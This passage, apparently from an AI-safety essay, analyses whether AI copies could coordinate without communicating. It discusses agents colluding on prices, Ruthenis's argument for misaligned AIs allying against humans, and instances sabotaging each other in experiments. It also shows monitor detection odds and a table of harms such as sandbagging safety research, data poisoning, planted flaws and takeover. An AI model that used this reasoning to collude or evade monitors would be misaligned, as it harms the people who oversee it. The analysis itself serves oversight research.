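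A commenter argued that the models were repeating common patterns from their training data rather than thinking about each other. The experimenter replied that Claude, in its written reasoning, had described the task as a search for a "Schelling point", a term not in the instructions. But the experimenter agreed that a comparison with models that weren't trying to match would be useful. Aharon and colleagues' free-choice results are close to that comparison and mostly support the commenter. The models can reason about a partner, but most of their agreement seems to come from being alike.

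### The mailbox that nobody used

OpenAI's agents also had some of the same ideas independently during the July incident. On the evening of 9 July, one agent set up a personal mailbox because the top level of the main message board had become too crowded. About five hours later, another agent had the same problem and also made a mailbox, and METR believes this second agent had not taken the idea from the first.

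The agents had the same idea of using mailboxes, but mailboxes caught on only after agents had seen each other's examples. Nobody ever wrote to the first mailbox. The second agent posted instructions for using its own, and a few minutes later it tried to leave a reply in another agent's mailbox, but that agent hadn't made one.

The agents also often seemed to understand one another's brief messages immediately. The first message on the main board, for example, asked in a few words for ideas about a bug with "no consumer", meaning that no other part of the program used its output. METR thought this would be hard to understand out of context, but the agents may have already shared the context because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

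Copies may therefore be able to coordinate with much shorter messages than people would need, which would give a monitor less to read. The agents still sent tens of thousands of messages in the following days.

### High prices without an agreement

Economists have long worried about tacit coordination between sellers. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues published simulations in which simple pricing programs learned by trial and error to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating. If one program undercut another, the other lowered its price for a while, which made undercutting unprofitable. The programs needed a very large number of rounds to learn this.

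Language models can do something similar without that practice. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods bought at the same wholesale price. Each agent's goal was to maximise its own profit, and in theory sellers in such a market should undercut each other until prices are close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still colluded by matching each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

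The board let each of these agents see what the others charged and respond. Copies that sabotage separate projects usually have no such feedback. A regulator can also see the board, but the prices alone would be weak evidence of collusion, because honest competitors may charge similar prices.

### Could AIs with different aims ally in silence?

In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Thane Ruthenis argues that misaligned AIs with different aims could find a common interest without discussing it, just as competing sellers all benefit from high prices. Yudkowsky made a similar claim in his dispute with Drexler.

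Ruthenis imagines several superintelligent AIs whose developers have set them to watch each other. The AIs would do best as a group by conspiring, but each has an incentive to betray the others. Ruthenis argues that for any situation and set of goals, some action is most likely to succeed, and that good reasoning means finding that action. As the AIs get better at reasoning, they should therefore reason more alike, and each could predict the others by examining its own thinking.

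An AI deciding whether to betray the other AIs would realise that they were making the same decision in the same way. If it chose betrayal, so would they, and all of them would lose. It would therefore cooperate and expect the others to do the same. People could not join this cooperation because they cannot reason as the AIs do, so neither side could predict the other well enough to make a deal. Ruthenis compares the AIs to two suspects who know each other so well that they invent the same alibi in separate interrogations, while a third suspect, whom they know less well, tells a different story.

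Some numbers help to show what this argument requires. Suppose two AIs get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both betray. If only one betrays, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An AI that expects the other to make the same choice with probability q can expect 3q from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from betraying. Cooperating is better if:

q > 5/7, or about 71%

The AI must also treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose. If it regards the other's choice as fixed, it will betray regardless of q, because betrayal gives it a better outcome whichever choice the other makes. Ruthenis expects superintelligent AIs to treat their choices as evidence, but nobody has built one yet. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated game of this type, they all settled on the same strategy and then betrayed each other at the same time, even though they could communicate.

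AIs with different aims would also have to agree on how to divide their gains. Aharon and colleagues tested a small version of this problem with a game in which two players decide separately who should get each disc on a board. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Language models did well, playing much as if they gave each disc to the closer player. Over ten games, a model paired with people's recorded choices scored a combined total of about 61 points, compared with 51 for two people. Two players who each claimed every disc would have lost a combined 42 points. Distance gave the players an obvious rule for sharing, but AIs dividing control of an economy might not have one.

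Another reader of Ruthenis's essay argued that AIs whose aims partly match people's would probably side with humanity, and that the fully misaligned ones would form an opposing alliance. Ruthenis agreed that this position was stronger than the one the essay attacks, but said that plenty of people hold the weaker one.

Another exchange was about a broader version of the argument, in which powerful parties combine against a weaker one because they can negotiate with each other more quickly and often. Ruthenis cites rival colonial powers as an example. The same reader replied that those powers mostly fought each other, and that some native peoples did much better than others, probably depending partly on which power they sided with. This version relies on frequent negotiation, so it offers little support for an alliance formed without exchanging messages.

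Another reader objected, much as Drexler does, that an AI would find it hard to conspire if it had no memory of earlier requests and didn't know who had sent a request or whether anyone was watching. But that description doesn't fit the agents in July, some of which ran for days.

### What silence costs

Copies that cannot communicate can repeat the same act, but they cannot pass on a discovery. Suppose each of 700 copies has a 1% chance of finding a password that they all need. About seven will find it, and only they can use it. If the copies share a message board, there is a 99.9% chance that all 700 will have the password.

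Copies also have trouble dividing up work, because the similarity that helps them make the same choice hinders them when they need to make different ones. Suppose a job has ten parts and each of ten copies chooses one. As before, each copy has a 60% chance of choosing the favourite, and the other nine parts are equally likely. On average, six copies will do the same part, and each of the other parts has only a 37% chance of being done by anyone. Anthropic saw this kind of duplication when it asked a group of agents to each create something impressive. More than half chose to build one of two kinds of program, even though they could have consulted each other.

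Copies lose less by not communicating if someone else has already divided the work among them. Anthropic compared two ways of using Claude Mythos Preview to look for security flaws in software. Separate agents, each assigned its own section of code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. A group of 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 using 27 million. About half of the group's flaws were outside the areas the separate agents searched, and within those areas the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. But the group's members could choose where to search, and they built tools and specialised in particular types of flaw.

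Copies that don't know about each other may fight. Anthropic told three instances of the same model to rewrite a program, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. Instances of every model tested quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose and started sabotaging each other's work. Mythos 5 instances reached a truce in 98% of runs, but in most runs with two older models, the conflict ended by force or didn't end. In many of the runs that ended in a truce, the instances left written apologies and explained their goals. Misaligned copies that shared an aim might also mistake one another for opponents if their assigned tasks conflicted.

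If one copy makes a mistake, the others are likely to make it too. In another experiment, agents that had no other way to coordinate all tried to push their jobs through a shared queue by checking it about 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Any agent might have done better by waiting, but none could propose that to the others.

Talking does not guarantee a better decision. Anthropic gave all four agents in each group the same evidence for the wrong option, and gave individual members facts that pointed to the right one. After a discussion, groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running on other models did so only 17–36% of the time. Weaker models might therefore lose little by not exchanging messages in decisions of this kind.

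Finally, a copy that exchanges no messages cannot learn whether the others have started, or warn them if it is caught. If monitors have a 0.5% chance of catching each of 1,000 copies that attempt the same sabotage, they have a 99% chance of catching at least one. The monitors can then search for the same sabotage elsewhere while the remaining copies carry on.

The copies' similarity also helps a developer that replays a situation to see what the model does. If copies choose a harmful act 60% of the time, a handful of runs should reveal it. If they choose it once in 1,000 times, the developer would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. The developer still has to think of the right situation, and the test can fail if the model recognises it.

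### Which harms could silent copies still do?

Not exchanging messages hinders copies least when they can all contribute by doing the same thing and small differences in timing or method don't matter. The table shows how this applies to the harms discussed earlier.

| Harm | Could copies do it without messages? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Staying silent about other AIs' misconduct | Yes | One copy that behaves differently could inform |
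| Deliberately poor work across safety research | Yes, if the same motive affects most copies | People may notice the pattern |
| Poisoned training data | Perhaps | No copy knows how much the others have added |
| Distorted government decisions | Perhaps, if all the copies favour the same policy | Copies may give officials conflicting accounts |
| Security flaws planted for later models | Perhaps | The later model has to guess where to look |
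| A large attack like the one on Hugging Face | Very unlikely | Copies cannot share credentials or build on each other's work |
| A lasting rogue deployment | Very unlikely | The first instance has to give new ones instructions |

Deliberately poor work is the most worrying of these, because it doesn't require a plan. If training has given a model a reason to hold back on safety research, each copy can act on that reason without knowing that any others exist. In February, Anthropic gave a reassuring estimate of the damage, but it assumed that people still took part in the research.

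A takeover would be much harder for AIs that did not exchange messages. The copies in Karnofsky's scenario have to obtain servers, money and human allies, and the AIs in *AI 2027* have to negotiate. Christiano's cascade depends less on messages, because many of the AIs could help by not intervening, and a war could signal to all of them when to do so. People would see the war too, and could respond by checking or shutting down the AIs they rely on, provided they could still manage without them.
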